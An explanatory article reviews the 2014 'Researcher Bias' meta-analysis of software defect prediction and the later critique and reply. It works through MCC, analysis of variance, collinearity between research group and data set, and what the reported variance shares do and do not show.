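# When the research group predicts the result better than the method: evidence from software engineering and its bearing on AI alignment research

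## What was being compared, and how is a research group's influence measured?

*Researcher Bias* (Shepperd, Bowes and Hall, 2014) pooled 600 results from experiments in software defect prediction, which uses data about code and its history to predict which parts of a program contain faults. The research group that ran an experiment accounted for about 31% of the variation in the results, while the prediction technique being tested accounted for about 1%.

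This finding is awkward for a field whose experiments are meant to compare techniques. Other researchers dispute it because groups also differ in the data they use. Researchers in AI alignment (making AI models behave as their developers intend) also use experiments to rank techniques, so the same doubt could apply there. How to interpret the finding depends largely on what the two percentages measure, and they are easy to misread.

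### Predicting faults and predicting effort

A software team can't test every part of a program equally hard, so defect prediction helps it decide where to look first. Each prediction is for one module. *ARFT-Transformer* (2026), a paper on one kind of bug prediction, lists packages, source files, classes, functions and single code changes as possible modules.

In a typical experiment, researchers use a project's history to label each module faulty or fault-free. They also measure each module. Shepperd and colleagues sort these measurements, called input metrics, into properties of the code itself (such as size and complexity), records of how the code changed between versions, and facts about how people developed it, such as the developers' experience. The researchers then run a learning algorithm on the metrics and labels of some of the modules to produce a classifier, a rule that predicts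 from a module's metrics whether it is faulty. Finally, they test the classifier by giving it the metrics of modules not used in training and comparing its predictions with the labels.

The test modules have to be new because a classifier can score well on its training data by fitting patterns that occur there only by chance. New data are scarce, so most researchers split one data set at random into training and test parts, repeat this many times, and average the results. This procedure is called cross-validation.

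Researchers compare ways of learning a classifier, such as decision trees, regression and neural networks, because nobody expects a single classifier to work for all software. The team that runs the comparison also has to choose the data, the input metrics and the measure of performance, and these choices vary between teams.

Predicting defects from tables of metrics is still the most popular form of the task, according to Peng, Xie and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding Software Defect Prediction*. They ran 16 classifiers on 36 benchmark data sets, whose modules were files, classes or functions.

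Effort estimation works in the same way, but it predicts how much work a software project will take. One of the data sets, collected by Jean-Marc Desharnais and described in *Analyzing the Stationarity Process in Software Effort Estimation Datasets* (2021), covers 81 projects from ten Canadian organisations, carried out between 1983 and 1988. Each project has 12 attributes. Size is in function points, which measure how much functionality the software delivers to its user, and effort is in person-hours. Researchers fit a predictor to some of the projects, then compare predicted with actual effort for the rest.

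Since the output is a number, a prediction can be wrong by a little or a lot. In *Evaluating prediction systems in software project estimation*, Shepperd and MacDonell (2012) measure error by taking the residual, which is the actual effort minus the predicted effort, and averaging its absolute value over all the test projects. They prefer this to the average percentage error, a popular measure in earlier studies, because the percentage measure favours methods that guess low. Suppose one project takes 10 hours and the prediction was 100, while another takes 100 hours and the prediction was 10. Both predictions miss by 90 hours, but the first error is 900% of the actual effort and the second is 90%.

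Shepperd and MacDonell also want every method compared with guessing, where the guess for a project is the actual effort of another project picked at random from the data. They score a method by the percentage by which its average error is lower than that of guessing. A method that scores zero or less isn't really predicting anything.

Many teams now estimate in story points, which have no unit and are scaled differently in each project. Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models*, tested four language models on 16 projects. Without any examples from the project, the language models predicted story points better than deep learning models trained on 80% of the data.

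### Scoring a classifier

In defect prediction every test module ends up in one of four boxes, which together make up the confusion matrix. Yao and Shepperd (2020), in *Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance*, give a small one for 100 modules, ten of them faulty:

| | Predicted faulty | Predicted fault-free |
|---|---|---|
| **Actually faulty** | 5 true positives (TP) | 5 false negatives (FN) |
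| **Actually fault-free** | 5 false positives (FP) | 85 true negatives (TN) |

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is 90% here, but it is a poor score when faults are rare. If 95% of modules are fault-free, as Shepperd and colleagues suppose, a rule that always predicts "no fault" is right 95% of the time but never finds a fault. The data sets behind their analysis were often imbalanced too, and in over 40% of them fewer than a fifth of the modules were faulty.

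In the matrix above, the same rule would reach 90% accuracy, equal to the classifier's. The rule can even beat a classifier. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. The classifier finds 80 of the 100 and raises 90 false alarms, so its accuracy is 89%, whereas never raising an alarm would have scored 90%.

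The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) deals with this by using all four boxes. It dates from 1975, when Matthews devised it for comparing chemical structures. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, describe it as the ordinary correlation coefficient, applied to the actual and the predicted classes:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FN \times FP}{\sqrt{R_1 \, R_2 \, C_1 \, C_2}}$$

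Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the row totals of the confusion matrix, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are its column totals.

For the 100 modules, the numerator is 5 × 85 − 5 × 5 = 400. The rows add up to 10 and 90, and so do the columns, so the denominator is √(10 × 90 × 10 × 90) = 900. The MCC is therefore 400/900, or about 0.44. A perfect classifier gets +1, coin tossing gets 0 on average, and a classifier that is wrong every time gets −1. If the matrix had only 5 true negatives instead of 85, the numerator would be 0, and so would the MCC.

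The rule that always predicts "no fault" has an empty column in its matrix, so the formula gives 0/0. Chicco and Jurman replace the zeros with a tiny number, let it shrink, and find that the coefficient goes to 0, which seems right for a rule that ignores its input.

MCC depends on the proportion of positive cases as well as on the classifier, as Baygin and colleagues point out. Their classifier catches 80% of the positives and wrongly flags 10% of the negatives, which gives an MCC of 0.56 when one case in ten is positive. If those two rates stay the same but only one case in a hundred is positive, the MCC drops to about 0.23. Two research groups could therefore apply equally good classifiers to different programs and report quite different MCCs.

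### Dividing up the variation

*Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues), a chapter in the handbook of the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, defines meta-analysis as the statistical combination of results from two or more separate studies. Glass (1976) introduced the term in *Primary, secondary and meta-analysis of research*. The usual aim is to estimate an effect more precisely than any single study can. Shepperd and colleagues instead wanted to find out why the results of defect prediction experiments disagree. The original experiments, or primary studies, had reported many different performance measures. Where a study didn't give the MCC, the three researchers calculated it from the confusion matrix data, which gave them 600 comparable values.

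Analysis of variance (ANOVA) divides the spread of such numbers among the factors that may account for it. In an invented example with one factor, group A reports MCC values of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, and group B reports 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. The mean of all six is 0.30.

The total variation is the sum of the squared distances from that mean. Group A contributes 0, 0.01 and 0.04, and group B contributes 0.04, 0.01 and 0, which makes 0.10 altogether. Now replace each result with the mean of its own group, 0.40 for A and 0.20 for B, so that only the difference between the groups is left. Each of the six values now lies 0.10 from the overall mean, and the sum of squares is 6 × 0.01 = 0.06. The other 0.04 is variation inside the groups. Eta squared is the factor's part of the total:

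$$\eta^2 = \frac{0.06}{0.10} = 0.60$$

The group accounts for 60% of the variation in these six results. The 31% in the 2014 study is the same kind of fraction (6.38 divided by 20.58), though it comes from an analysis of several factors at once.

Part of any such share can be due to chance. If the six results were split at random into two groups of three, the group label would still account for 20% of the variation on average. With 23 groups and 600 results, as in the 2014 study, the average would be just under 4%. It would be higher if results from the same paper tend to resemble each other, which seems likely.

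A large share for the group doesn't by itself mean that groups disagree about which technique is best. Suppose the six results come from three classifiers, X, Y and Z, which each group tried once. Here are two ways in which group B's three numbers could fall:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Group B, if it agrees with A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Group B, if it disagrees | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

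The group's share is 60% either way, because the order of B's numbers doesn't affect B's mean. If B agrees with A, the classifier accounts for the remaining 40%. Both groups put Z first, though B's numbers are lower throughout, and a reader choosing a classifier could trust either group. If B disagrees, the three classifiers have the same average, 0.30, and the classifier's share is zero. The remaining 40% then comes from the group-by-method interaction, the variation that arises because one method's advantage over another differs between groups. Group A would recommend Z and group B would recommend X. The classifier's share can therefore be close to zero even when classifiers differ greatly within every group.

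### What it means to "explain" 31%

Statisticians often say that a factor "explains" part of the variation. The word is misleading, because eta squared shows only that results differ from group to group, whatever the reason. Shepperd and colleagues put the word in quotation marks. As a warning, they also cite a meta-analysis in epidemiology that suggested smoking causes suicide. The social and mental states that lead to suicide probably also tend to go with smoking. When critics challenged the 2014 study, Shepperd, Hall and Bowes (2017) agreed in *Authors’ Reply to “Comments on ‘Researcher Bias’”* that "association does not imply causality".

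The 2014 study grouped researchers by shared authorship, so if A and B wrote one paper, and B and C wrote another, then A, B and C are one group. The group label therefore stands for everything its members have in common. Shepperd and colleagues mention prior knowledge, skill in statistics and data processing, interests, opportunities and contacts with practitioners, and the 2017 reply adds the group's preferred analysis technique. Bias, the word in the study's title, is another possible factor, and an analysis of variance on group labels can't separate its effect from those of the others.

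The group label also reflects the data the group usually works with. A group that studied only programs with few faults would tend to report low MCC values however good its classifiers were, and an analysis with group as its only factor would attribute the whole difference to the group.

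## What did the 2014 meta-analysis of defect prediction find?

Martin Shepperd presented an early version of the analysis, covering 18 papers, at a workshop in London in October 2011, under the title "It doesn't matter what you do but does matter who does it!" Shape of Code's *Predictive Modeling* (2011), a blog post by a member of the audience, reports that the best predictor of whether two papers agreed was co-authorship, with a figure of "over 60%", and that the technique made very little difference. The post doesn't explain what the 60% is a share of, so it is hard to compare with the 31% that Shepperd, Bowes and Hall published three years later. The blogger suspected that each group was doing something it hadn't written down, perhaps using different software packages or tuning settings.

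The 2014 version covers 42 papers and includes three other factors besides the group, one of which is the data.

### From 208 papers to 42

The papers came from *A Systematic Literature Review on Fault Prediction Performance in Software Engineering*, which Hall and Bowes had written with Beecham and other colleagues. They searched databases, journals and conference proceedings for work published between 2000 and 2010, and narrowed 2,073 papers to 208 empirical studies that set out to predict faults in code.

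Two reviewers then checked each of the 208 studies for the facts needed to interpret its results, and only 36 passed. Of the rest, 41 made no real prediction, because they only reported correlations or tested a model on the data used to build it. Another 114 left out basic information about the software, such as its size, maturity or programming language.

Shepperd and colleagues needed studies that classify modules as faulty or fault-free, since only those have a confusion matrix. Of the 36 studies, 23 did this, and the other 13 predicted how many faults a module has. Shepperd and colleagues then added 24 studies that used data released by NASA. Hall and colleagues had rejected these only because they could not find out whether the NASA systems were new or had been through many releases, but Shepperd and colleagues found more information about the data elsewhere. Five of the resulting 47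 studies didn't contain enough numbers to reconstruct a confusion matrix, which left 42 studies with 600 results.

Because Shepperd and colleagues put the NASA studies back in, NASA data account for 351 of the 600 results. Data from Eclipse, an open-source programming tool, account for another 126, so about four fifths of the results come from two sources. Shepperd and colleagues knew that the NASA data had quality problems. They kept the data because they thought the data were typical of the field, and because they wanted to know why results vary, not which classifier is best.

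Hall and colleagues had planned to pool the numbers but decided against it, because the studies differed so much in their software and models that a combined estimate might be unsafe. They compared the results informally instead and concluded that simple techniques such as logistic regression tended to do well. Their worry applies less to the 2014 analysis, which tries to explain the differences between studies. It still applies in part, because an analysis of variance can only divide the variation among recorded factors.

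### Putting every result on one scale

Few of the studies reported a full confusion matrix. *Comparing the performance of fault prediction models which report multiple performance measures* (Bowes, Hall and Gray, 2012) gives a method for recovering one from the figures a paper did report. The meta-analysis cites the journal version of this method, *DConfusion* (Bowes, Hall and Gray, 2014).

One of their worked cases is a 2007 paper by Catal, Diri and Ozumut, which is among the 42. It gives three figures for a classifier. The accuracy is 0.641. The precision, meaning the share of flagged modules that really are faulty, is 0.682, and the recall, the share of faulty modules that the classifier flags, is 0.621. Call these $a$, $p$ and $r$, and let $d$ be the unknown proportion of modules that are faulty. The classifier then misses faults in a proportion $d(1-r)$ of all modules and raises false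 alarms on a proportion $dr(1-p)/p$. Those are the only two kinds of error, so together they must equal $1-a$. Solving for $d$ gives

$$d = \frac{p(1-a)}{p + r - 2pr} = 0.537$$

As proportions of all modules, true positives are then $dr = 0.333$, false negatives 0.204, false positives 0.155 and true negatives 0.308. These give an MCC of 0.28.

The method also exposed mistakes. Two of the 42 papers had used their own definitions of standard measures, which their authors confirmed by email. Another mistake was in a much-cited 2008 paper by Elish and Elish, not among the 42, on support vector machines, a type of classifier. It reported a recall of 1.00 on one NASA data set. Bowes and colleagues worked backwards from the published figures and got a fault rate of 90%, but only about 10% of the modules in that data set are faulty. The figures apparently described how well the classifier recognised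 fault-free modules, which is easy when nearly all modules are fault-free. Recall for the faulty modules was about 3%.

The recovered matrices aren't exact, because most papers print rounded averages over many rounds of cross-validation. In one case, the rounding gave a cell a slightly negative number of modules. Random errors like this would add to the unexplained variation. But a group that always reports its results in the same unusual way could introduce the same error every time, and the analysis would count that error as part of the group effect.

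The 600 MCC values average 0.31 and range from −0.50 to 0.99. Many are close to zero, where a classifier does no better than guessing. Scores rose slightly between 2002 and 2010, but the year accounts for only about 1% of the variation and the trend isn't statistically significant.

### How the results were sorted

Two of the three researchers read each paper independently and sorted its results by four factors. The third looked for disagreements, which the three then settled by discussion.

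The meta-analysis grouped classifiers into eight broad categories, including one for simple benchmarks. Decision trees, regression and Bayesian methods make up 72% of the results. It merged 87 data sets into 24 families, so that different versions of the same program count as one. It also grouped input metrics into seven categories, though 507 of the 600 results used only measurements of the code itself.

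These categories are coarse. If one kind of decision tree beats another, the difference doesn't count towards the classifier's share, because both belong to the same family. Similarly, the "NASA" category includes one data set with faults in 0.4% of its modules and another with faults in about 15%. Shepperd and colleagues expected finer categories to make the effects larger, which is plausible. But the coarseness doesn't affect all four factors equally, because they merged classifiers and data sets into families while giving every research group its own category.

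The largest co-authorship group has ten researchers and four papers. Christian Bird and Adrian Schröter both belong to it because other co-authors connect them, although they wrote none of the four papers together. Only co-authorship on the 42 papers counts as a link, so Menzies is in a different group from Caglayan and Turhan, even though the reference list credits all three, with four others, for a shared repository of software data.

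Of the 23 groups, 15 have only one paper in the sample. For those 15, which supply 233 of the results, there is no way to separate the group's influence from that of the paper's particular data and set-up. The groups with several papers only partly solve this problem. If someone sorted 42 equally weighted papers at random into 23 groups, the group label would still account for 22/41, or 54%, of the variation between papers on average. Part of what the analysis attributes to groups may therefore be ordinary variation between papers.

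### The shares, one at a time and together

Shepperd and colleagues first ran a separate analysis of variance for each factor, ignoring the other three:

| Factor on its own | Share of the variation in MCC |
|---|---|
| Research group | 31.0% |
| Data set family | 31.0% |
| Input metrics | 12.4% |
| Classifier family | 8.2% |

They then put all four into one model, along with the interactions between them, and dropped the terms that weren't significant:

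| Term in the joint model | Degrees of freedom | Sum of squares | Share of the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research group | 22 | 6.38 | 31.0% |
| Data set family | 20 | 2.31 | 11.2% |
| Group-by-classifier interaction | 33 | 1.36 | 6.6% |
| Input metrics | 5 | 1.07 | 5.2% |
| Classifier family | 7 | 0.26 | 1.3% |
| Group-by-data-set interaction | 2 | 0.22 | 1.0% |
| Residual (unexplained) | 510 | 8.98 | 43.6% |

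The classifier's share falls from 8.2% to 1.3% because the factors overlap. De Carvalho, Pozo and Vergilio's group, for example, has two papers in the sample, both about particle swarm optimisation, a method that searches for good prediction rules. If that group's scores are unusually high or low, the difference could be due to the method or to the group. An analysis with the classifier as its only factor attributes all of the difference to the classifier. The joint model takes the factors in a fixed order and attributes to each one only the variation that earlier factors haven't accounted for. Shepperd and colleagues entered the research group first and the classifier last of the four factors, so the model attributed any variation the two shared to the group.

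This procedure is standard, and Shepperd and colleagues defended it in their 2017 reply as the usual practice of entering factors in order of importance. But the top two factors were almost tied. On its own, the research group accounts for 31.01% of the variation and the data set family for 31.00%. Together they account for 42.2% in the joint model, regardless of order. If the data set family had been entered first, it would have kept its 31.0% and left about 11.2% for the group. The paper doesn't report that version, but it follows from the two tables. Roughly 20% of the variation is therefore shared between the two factors, and the order of entry alone determines which factor is credited with it.

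A fairer test of what the research group adds is to leave it out of the model. When Shepperd and colleagues did this, the model explained 35% of the variation, compared with a little over 56% for the full model. The group therefore adds about 21 percentage points to what the data, input metrics and classifier explain. That is still a large contribution, though it includes the group's interactions with those factors as well as its direct effect.

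The unexplained 43.6% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.13 in MCC among results with the same research group, data family, metrics and classifier family. Shepperd and colleagues conclude that experiments like these are unlikely to detect small differences between classifiers.

### Is the group really 25 times as important?

According to the paper, the variation due to the research group "could be seen as twenty five times higher" than that due to the classifier. The number comes from dividing 6.38 by 0.26. According to a footnote, the exact ratio depends on the analysis, but the group dominated in every model examined.

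One possible objection is that the research group accounts for more variation by chance, since it has 23 categories and the classifier has only eight. We can correct for this using degrees of freedom, which are one less than the number of categories for a factor considered alone. The paper doesn't make this correction, but its table contains the necessary numbers.

The residual mean square is 8.98/510, or 0.0176, which is roughly what each degree of freedom would contribute if its factor had no effect. The research group has 22 degrees of freedom, so chance alone would contribute 22 × 0.0176 = 0.39. Subtracting that from the group's 6.38 leaves 5.99, about 29% of the total of 20.58. The same correction reduces the classifier's share from 1.3% to about 0.7% and the group-by-classifier interaction from 6.6% to 3.8%.

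So the number of categories doesn't explain the group's large share. The correction raises the ratio of the group's share to the classifier's to about 44, because it removes about half of the classifier's tiny share. However, the correction treats results from the same paper as independent, so it probably allows too little for chance.

Other reasonable calculations give much smaller ratios. When each factor is analyzed alone, the group's share is about four times the classifier's, a figure that Shepperd and colleagues also give in their reply. Entering the data set before the group would lower the ratio in the joint model to about nine. These ratios compare squared distances, so in units of MCC, a ratio of 25 means that the differences between groups are about five times as large as those between classifiers, and a ratio of four means that they are twice as large. In the single-factor analyses,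 a group's average typically lies about 0.10 from the overall average of 0.31, and a classifier family's average lies about 0.05 from it.

Shepperd and colleagues also worried about how sparse their data were. Four factors with 23, 24, 7 and 8 categories make 30,912 possible combinations, and 600 results can cover only a small fraction of them. So they repeated the analysis on the NASA and Eclipse results separately, using only the most common type of input metric. The research group accounted for between 5 and 60 times as much variation as the classifier. Critics who reanalysed the Eclipse results in 2016 with a different model found a much smaller gap.

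All of these ratios are above one, so in this sample the research group predicts a result better than the classifier family does. The data don't establish how many times better.

### What a group effect does to a ranking

"It matters more who does the work than what is done", Shepperd and colleagues write in their abstract. Someone choosing a classifier might conclude that comparisons between classifiers are worthless. That doesn't follow from the 31%, since groups whose scores differ widely can still agree on a ranking, as in the earlier example with three classifiers. In a more extreme invented case, two groups each test methods X and Y:

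| | Method X | Method Y | Advantage of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Group B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The group accounts for 94% of the variation (0.04 out of a total of 0.0425) and the method for the remaining 6%.

That is three times the share in the 2014 study, but it doesn't distort the comparison between the methods. Both groups find that X is better by the same amount. Whatever raises group A's scores raises them equally for both methods, so it cancels out when A subtracts one method's score from the other's.

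Now swap group B's two scores:

| | Method X | Method Y | Advantage of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Group B | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.05 |

The group still accounts for 94%, but the remaining 6% is now group-by-method interaction, and the two groups recommend different methods. The interaction is the threat to a ranking of methods, and the size of the group effect doesn't show whether there is an interaction.

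The most relevant figure in the 2014 study is therefore the 6.6% for the group-by-classifier interaction, or 3.8% after the correction for chance. It is much smaller than the 31% and has attracted much less attention, but it is about five times the classifier's own share. This suggests that a classifier's advantage depends heavily on who tests it.

Part of that gap comes from the interaction's 33 degrees of freedom, compared with seven for the classifier. Per degree of freedom the two are about equal, at 0.041 for the interaction and 0.037 for the classifier. That still gives a new group little basis for choosing a classifier that will work well for it. If some families were reliably better than others, the differences between their averages should clearly exceed the variation in their advantages from group to group, and they don't. The comparison is approximate because the groups didn't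 all test the same families. Shepperd and colleagues compare the classifier with the residual instead, and by that test its effect is just significant (p = 0.04).

An interaction can leave the ranking unchanged. For example, X could beat Y by 0.05 in one group and by 0.20 in another, and both groups would still choose X. The paper doesn't report how often groups disagreed about which family was better, and this could be only partly determined from the data because most groups tried only a few families. The interaction has 33 degrees of freedom, but it would have 22 × 7 = 154 if every group had tried every family.

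### Expertise, bias and the three recommendations

Shepperd and colleagues offer two explanations for the group effect and regard them as complementary. The first is that groups differ in expertise. They quote a 1994 book by Michie, Spiegelhalter and Taylor on comparing machine learning methods, which observed that researchers often have a "pet" algorithm that they know well and are less expert in the others. The second is researcher bias, an unintentional tendency to find what one expects. Their evidence for this comes from other fields and includes an experiment in which student scientists favoured evidence that confirmed their hypotheses. They stress that they don't mean either explanation as an insult.

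Neither explanation is based on evidence from the 42 studies, since nobody measured the groups' skill or compared their expectations with their results. The explanations also fit the interaction better than they fit the 31%. If groups with different favourite algorithms each tune their own carefully and run the competitors on default settings, each group will raise its favourite's score relative to the others, which produces a group-by-classifier interaction. A group effect requires something that moves all of a group's scores in the same direction. This could be general skill, a habit of publishing only the best results, or a choice of software in which faults are easy to predict. A favourite algorithm can also contribute if the group publishes results for nothing else, because the group then has no other score to compare it with.

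Shepperd and colleagues found no significant interaction between classifier and data set. They took this to rule out one innocent explanation for the classifier's small share, namely that each classifier works well on some kinds of software and badly on others, so that the differences cancel out on average. However, the analysis used data families as broad as "NASA", so it could easily have missed such an interaction.

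The 2014 meta-analysis recommends blind analysis, better reporting of how experiments are run, and joint studies in which each group contributes the techniques it knows best. It argues that there is "little point in conducting further primary studies" until the differences between research groups are dealt with. The results don't justify going that far, because a study that compares several classifiers on the same data can still rank them soundly when groups' average scores differ widely. How much the recommendations would help also depends on why the groups differ. Blind analysis can reduce bias, but it can't remove differences that arise because groups study different software, a possibility that critics raised in 2016.

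## Does the group matter, or the data that each group used?

Suppose group A runs all its experiments on data set 1 and group B runs all of its experiments on data set 2. A's MCC values average 0.40 and B's average 0.20:

| | Data set 1 | Data set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.40 | no results |
| Group B | no results | 0.20 |

Group A may be better at building classifiers, or faults may be easier to predict in data set 1. The results fit both explanations equally well. In the earlier example, the values were 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 for A, and 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 for B. Whichever variable enters the analysis of variance first, group or data set, accounts for 60% of the variation. The other accounts for none, because it adds no information once the first is in the model.

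This overlap between explanatory factors is called collinearity. It doesn't matter for predicting scores, since either label predicts them equally well, but it does matter for finding out which factor is responsible. A thousand more results of the same kind wouldn't settle that question, but a result for one of the empty cells would help. If A averaged about 0.20 on data set 2, the difference would lie in the data, and if A averaged about 0.40 there, it would lie in the group.

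The 2014 data have a milder form of this problem. The 24 data families should have 23 degrees of freedom, but in the joint model they have only 20. The other three comparisons between data families coincide exactly with comparisons between groups, as in the example. The model also has only 2 of the 506 degrees of freedom that a full crossing would give for the interaction between group and data. This interaction can be detected only where several groups worked on several of the same data families, which rarely happened.

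### Measuring the overlap

Shepperd and colleagues had put their data and code online, so other researchers could check how serious the overlap was. Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) suspected in *Comments on "Researcher Bias"* that research groups reuse the same data, input metrics and classifiers across studies.

They measured the overlap with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for two unrelated labels to 1 for the strongest possible association. It starts from a table that counts how many results have each combination of labels, such as group 5 with Eclipse data. The chi-squared statistic, $\chi^2$, measures how far these counts are from what unrelated labels would produce. Then

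$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,(k-1)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of results and $k$ is the number of categories of whichever label has fewer. With many categories, V is above zero even for random labels. The last column below gives roughly the value to expect from chance, if the 600 results are independent:

| Pair of factors | Cramér's V | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| Research group and input metrics | 0.65 | 0.19 |
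| Research group and data family | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Input metrics and data family | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Research group and classifier family | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Data family and classifier family | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Input metrics and classifier family | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The three largest values all involve factors other than the classifier, and the critique is mostly about those values. But the group overlaps with the classifier almost as much as with the data, so the comparison between group and classifier is also uncertain.

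Of the 23 groups, 13 used only one data family. Nine of those 13 used only NASA data, which come with only one family of input metrics, code measurements. For these nine, the group's name always occurs with the labels "NASA" and "code measurements".

Next, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues tested how much the order in which factors enter a model matters. Four factors can enter in 24 orders. They drew 600 results at random from the original 600, with replacement, so some results appeared several times and others not at all. They fitted all 24 models to this sample and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. This method, called the bootstrap, shows how much an estimate would vary if the data had been slightly different.

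The research group and the data family accounted for similar shares of the variation. Each accounted for more the earlier it entered the analysis, so whichever of the two came first looked more important. The near tie between them in the 2014 tables already implied this, but the bootstrap showed that it wasn't due to just a few results. The bootstrap probably makes the estimates look more precise than they are, because it resamples single results rather than whole papers.

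### Eclipse: group or input metrics?

To take the data family out of the question, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues kept only the results on Eclipse. Seven groups had produced these, with six families of input metrics and six families of classifier. The critics passed over the larger NASA subset because many groups had used it with only one family of metrics. Since group and metrics overlap so strongly, they fitted two models, one without the metrics and one without the group:

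| | Group model | Metrics model |
|---|---|---|
| Research group | 0.127 | left out |
| Input metrics | left out | 0.235 |
| Classifier family | 0.122 | 0.113 |
| Interaction with classifier | 0.022 | 0.163 |

These numbers are partial eta squared. Unlike the eta squared in the earlier tables, it leaves the other factors out of the denominator:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{factor}} + SS_{\text{residual}}}$$

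In the 2014 joint model, the sum of squares is 6.38 for the research group and 8.98 for the residual. The group's partial eta squared is therefore 6.38/15.36, or 0.42, though its share of the total is 0.31. The two measures are equal in a model with only one factor. Partial values don't have to sum to a fixed total, and they rise when other factors in the model reduce the residual. That makes it risky to compare the 0.127 from one model with the 0.235 from the other.

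The critics' better argument is that the metrics model fits the data better than the group model. Adjusted R², the proportion of variation a model explains after a penalty for complexity, was 0.36 for the metrics model and 0.19 for the group model. The Akaike information criterion, which also weighs fit against complexity, was better for the metrics model too (−105 against −77; lower is better). So for Eclipse, the kind of input metrics used is a better guide to a result than the group that produced it. The group's figure is also barely higher than the classifier's here, at 0.127 against 0.122.

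That near tie is hard to interpret, though, because group and classifier overlap heavily in the Eclipse data. An appendix to the doctoral thesis of the critique's first author, Tantithamthavorn (2016), *Towards a Better Understanding of the Impact of Experimental Components*, gives the full output of the analysis, including a check of how well one factor in each model predicts the other. The R² is 0.279 in the metrics model, so metrics and classifier are fairly distinct, but it is 0.785 in the group model. The group model still passed because the check flagged factors as redundant only above 0.9. The critique removed the overlap between group and metrics but left most of the overlap between group and classifier.

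### The reply and the NASA results

Shepperd and colleagues replied online in 2017 and in print in 2018. They conceded that the order of entry determines how shared variation is divided. Their main complaint was that Eclipse provides only 126 of the 600 results, or 21%, and only seven of the 23 groups.

Losing groups is the more serious problem, because seven groups give only a very rough idea of how much groups differ in general. Even if the seven were a random sample and their true averages were known exactly, the 95% interval for the variance between groups would run from about 0.4 to almost 5 times the estimate. Losing results matters less, because the full 600 don't separate the factors either.

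The reply also argues that collinear factors can't improve a model's overall fit, since they carry the same information. This is correct, so the four factors and their interactions do account for a little over 56% of the variation. But we can't use this argument to work out how much of the 56% is due to each of them.

The reply's new evidence is an analysis of the NASA results, alongside a second analysis of Eclipse. Both use ordinary eta squared:

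| | Eclipse | NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 126 | 351 |
| Research groups | 7 | 14 |
| Share of research group | 3.6% | 21.2% |
| Share of input metrics | 17.8% | same for all |
| Share of classifier family | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Share of group-by-classifier interaction | not listed | 7.8% |

On NASA data, the group accounts for about four times as much variation as the classifier. Chance doesn't explain this, since assigning 14 labels at random to the 351 results would account for under 4% of the variation on average. Differences between families of input metrics don't explain it either, because the NASA results all use the same family. This is the best evidence in the exchange that something about the group matters beyond the broad type of data and metrics.

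However, "NASA" is a collection of data sets, so groups compared within that family may still have used different data. Tantithamthavorn lists the proportion of faulty modules in cleaned-up versions of these data sets, including 2% for PC2 and 35% for MC2. Consider a classifier that finds 80% of the faulty modules and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Its MCC would be 0.32 at PC2's fault rate and 0.70 at MC2's. Two groups with equally good classifiers could therefore get very different scores on "NASA" data just because they chose different data sets. Neither side analysed the individual data sets, so nobody knows how much of the 21.2% comes from this choice.

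The Eclipse column gives the reply much less support. The reply points out that the group still accounts for more variation than the classifier, at 3.6% against 2.4%. But seven labels assigned at random to the 126 results would account for nearly 5% on average, and six would account for 4%, so neither share can be distinguished from noise. The input metrics account for 17.8%, about five times as much as the group, which is what the critics had claimed.

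The reply gives a p-value below 0.0001 for the group's 3.6% share. With 126 results and the other shares in the table, a share that small can't be that significant, so one of the two figures may be a misprint. If the true share is larger than 3.6%, the Eclipse results support the reply more than they appear to.

The reply also plots the spread of scores for each group and each classifier family. On both subsets, scores vary more between groups than between classifier families, except for some very poor results from support vector machines on Eclipse. Each plot groups the scores by only one factor, so the differences between groups on Eclipse could still come from the input metrics each group used.

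### Why the two papers disagree about the same 126 results

The critique puts the research group's influence on Eclipse results at 0.127, and the reply puts it at 3.6%. Oddly, the critique's figure is larger.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of measure. Using the critique's fit statistics, its 0.127 converts to about 10% of the total variation. The rest of the gap, from 10% down to 3.6%, probably comes from the input metrics. The critics' group model leaves them out, so it attributes to the group the variation that the group shares with the metrics. The reply's model includes group, metrics and classifier together, so it doesn't automatically attribute that shared variation to the group.

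The reply doesn't give the order in which the factors entered its model. In 2014, Shepperd and colleagues entered the largest factor first, which on Eclipse would be the metrics. The group would then account only for what the metrics left unexplained, which fits its small share. If the 3.6% is correct, the reply's own model supports the critics' conclusion about Eclipse more strongly than the critics' model does.

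The Eclipse and NASA results don't contradict each other, because the two subsets address different questions. In the Eclipse subset, both the research group and the input metrics vary, so their effects can be compared, but there are few groups. The NASA subset has twice as many groups and shows that they differ when the metrics are of one kind, but it can't show whether metrics matter more than the group. Groups working on Eclipse may have differed mainly in their metrics, and groups working on NASA data in something else.

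### A rival explanation or one of the channels?

The critics conclude that the group's association with performance has "more to do with the tendency of researchers to reuse experimental components", and they present this as an alternative to the 2014 interpretation. But researchers choose which components to reuse, and that choice is one way a group could influence its results.

The data that each group used may be an alternative explanation for the group effect, or they may be a means by which the group affects the result. An analysis of variance can't distinguish between these because it contains no information about what causes what. Frattini, Fischbach and colleagues (2024), in *Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses*, propose that researchers in software engineering write down their causal assumptions before they choose a statistical model. The assumptions form a graph, with an arrow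 from each cause to its effect, and the graph determines which variables belong in the model.

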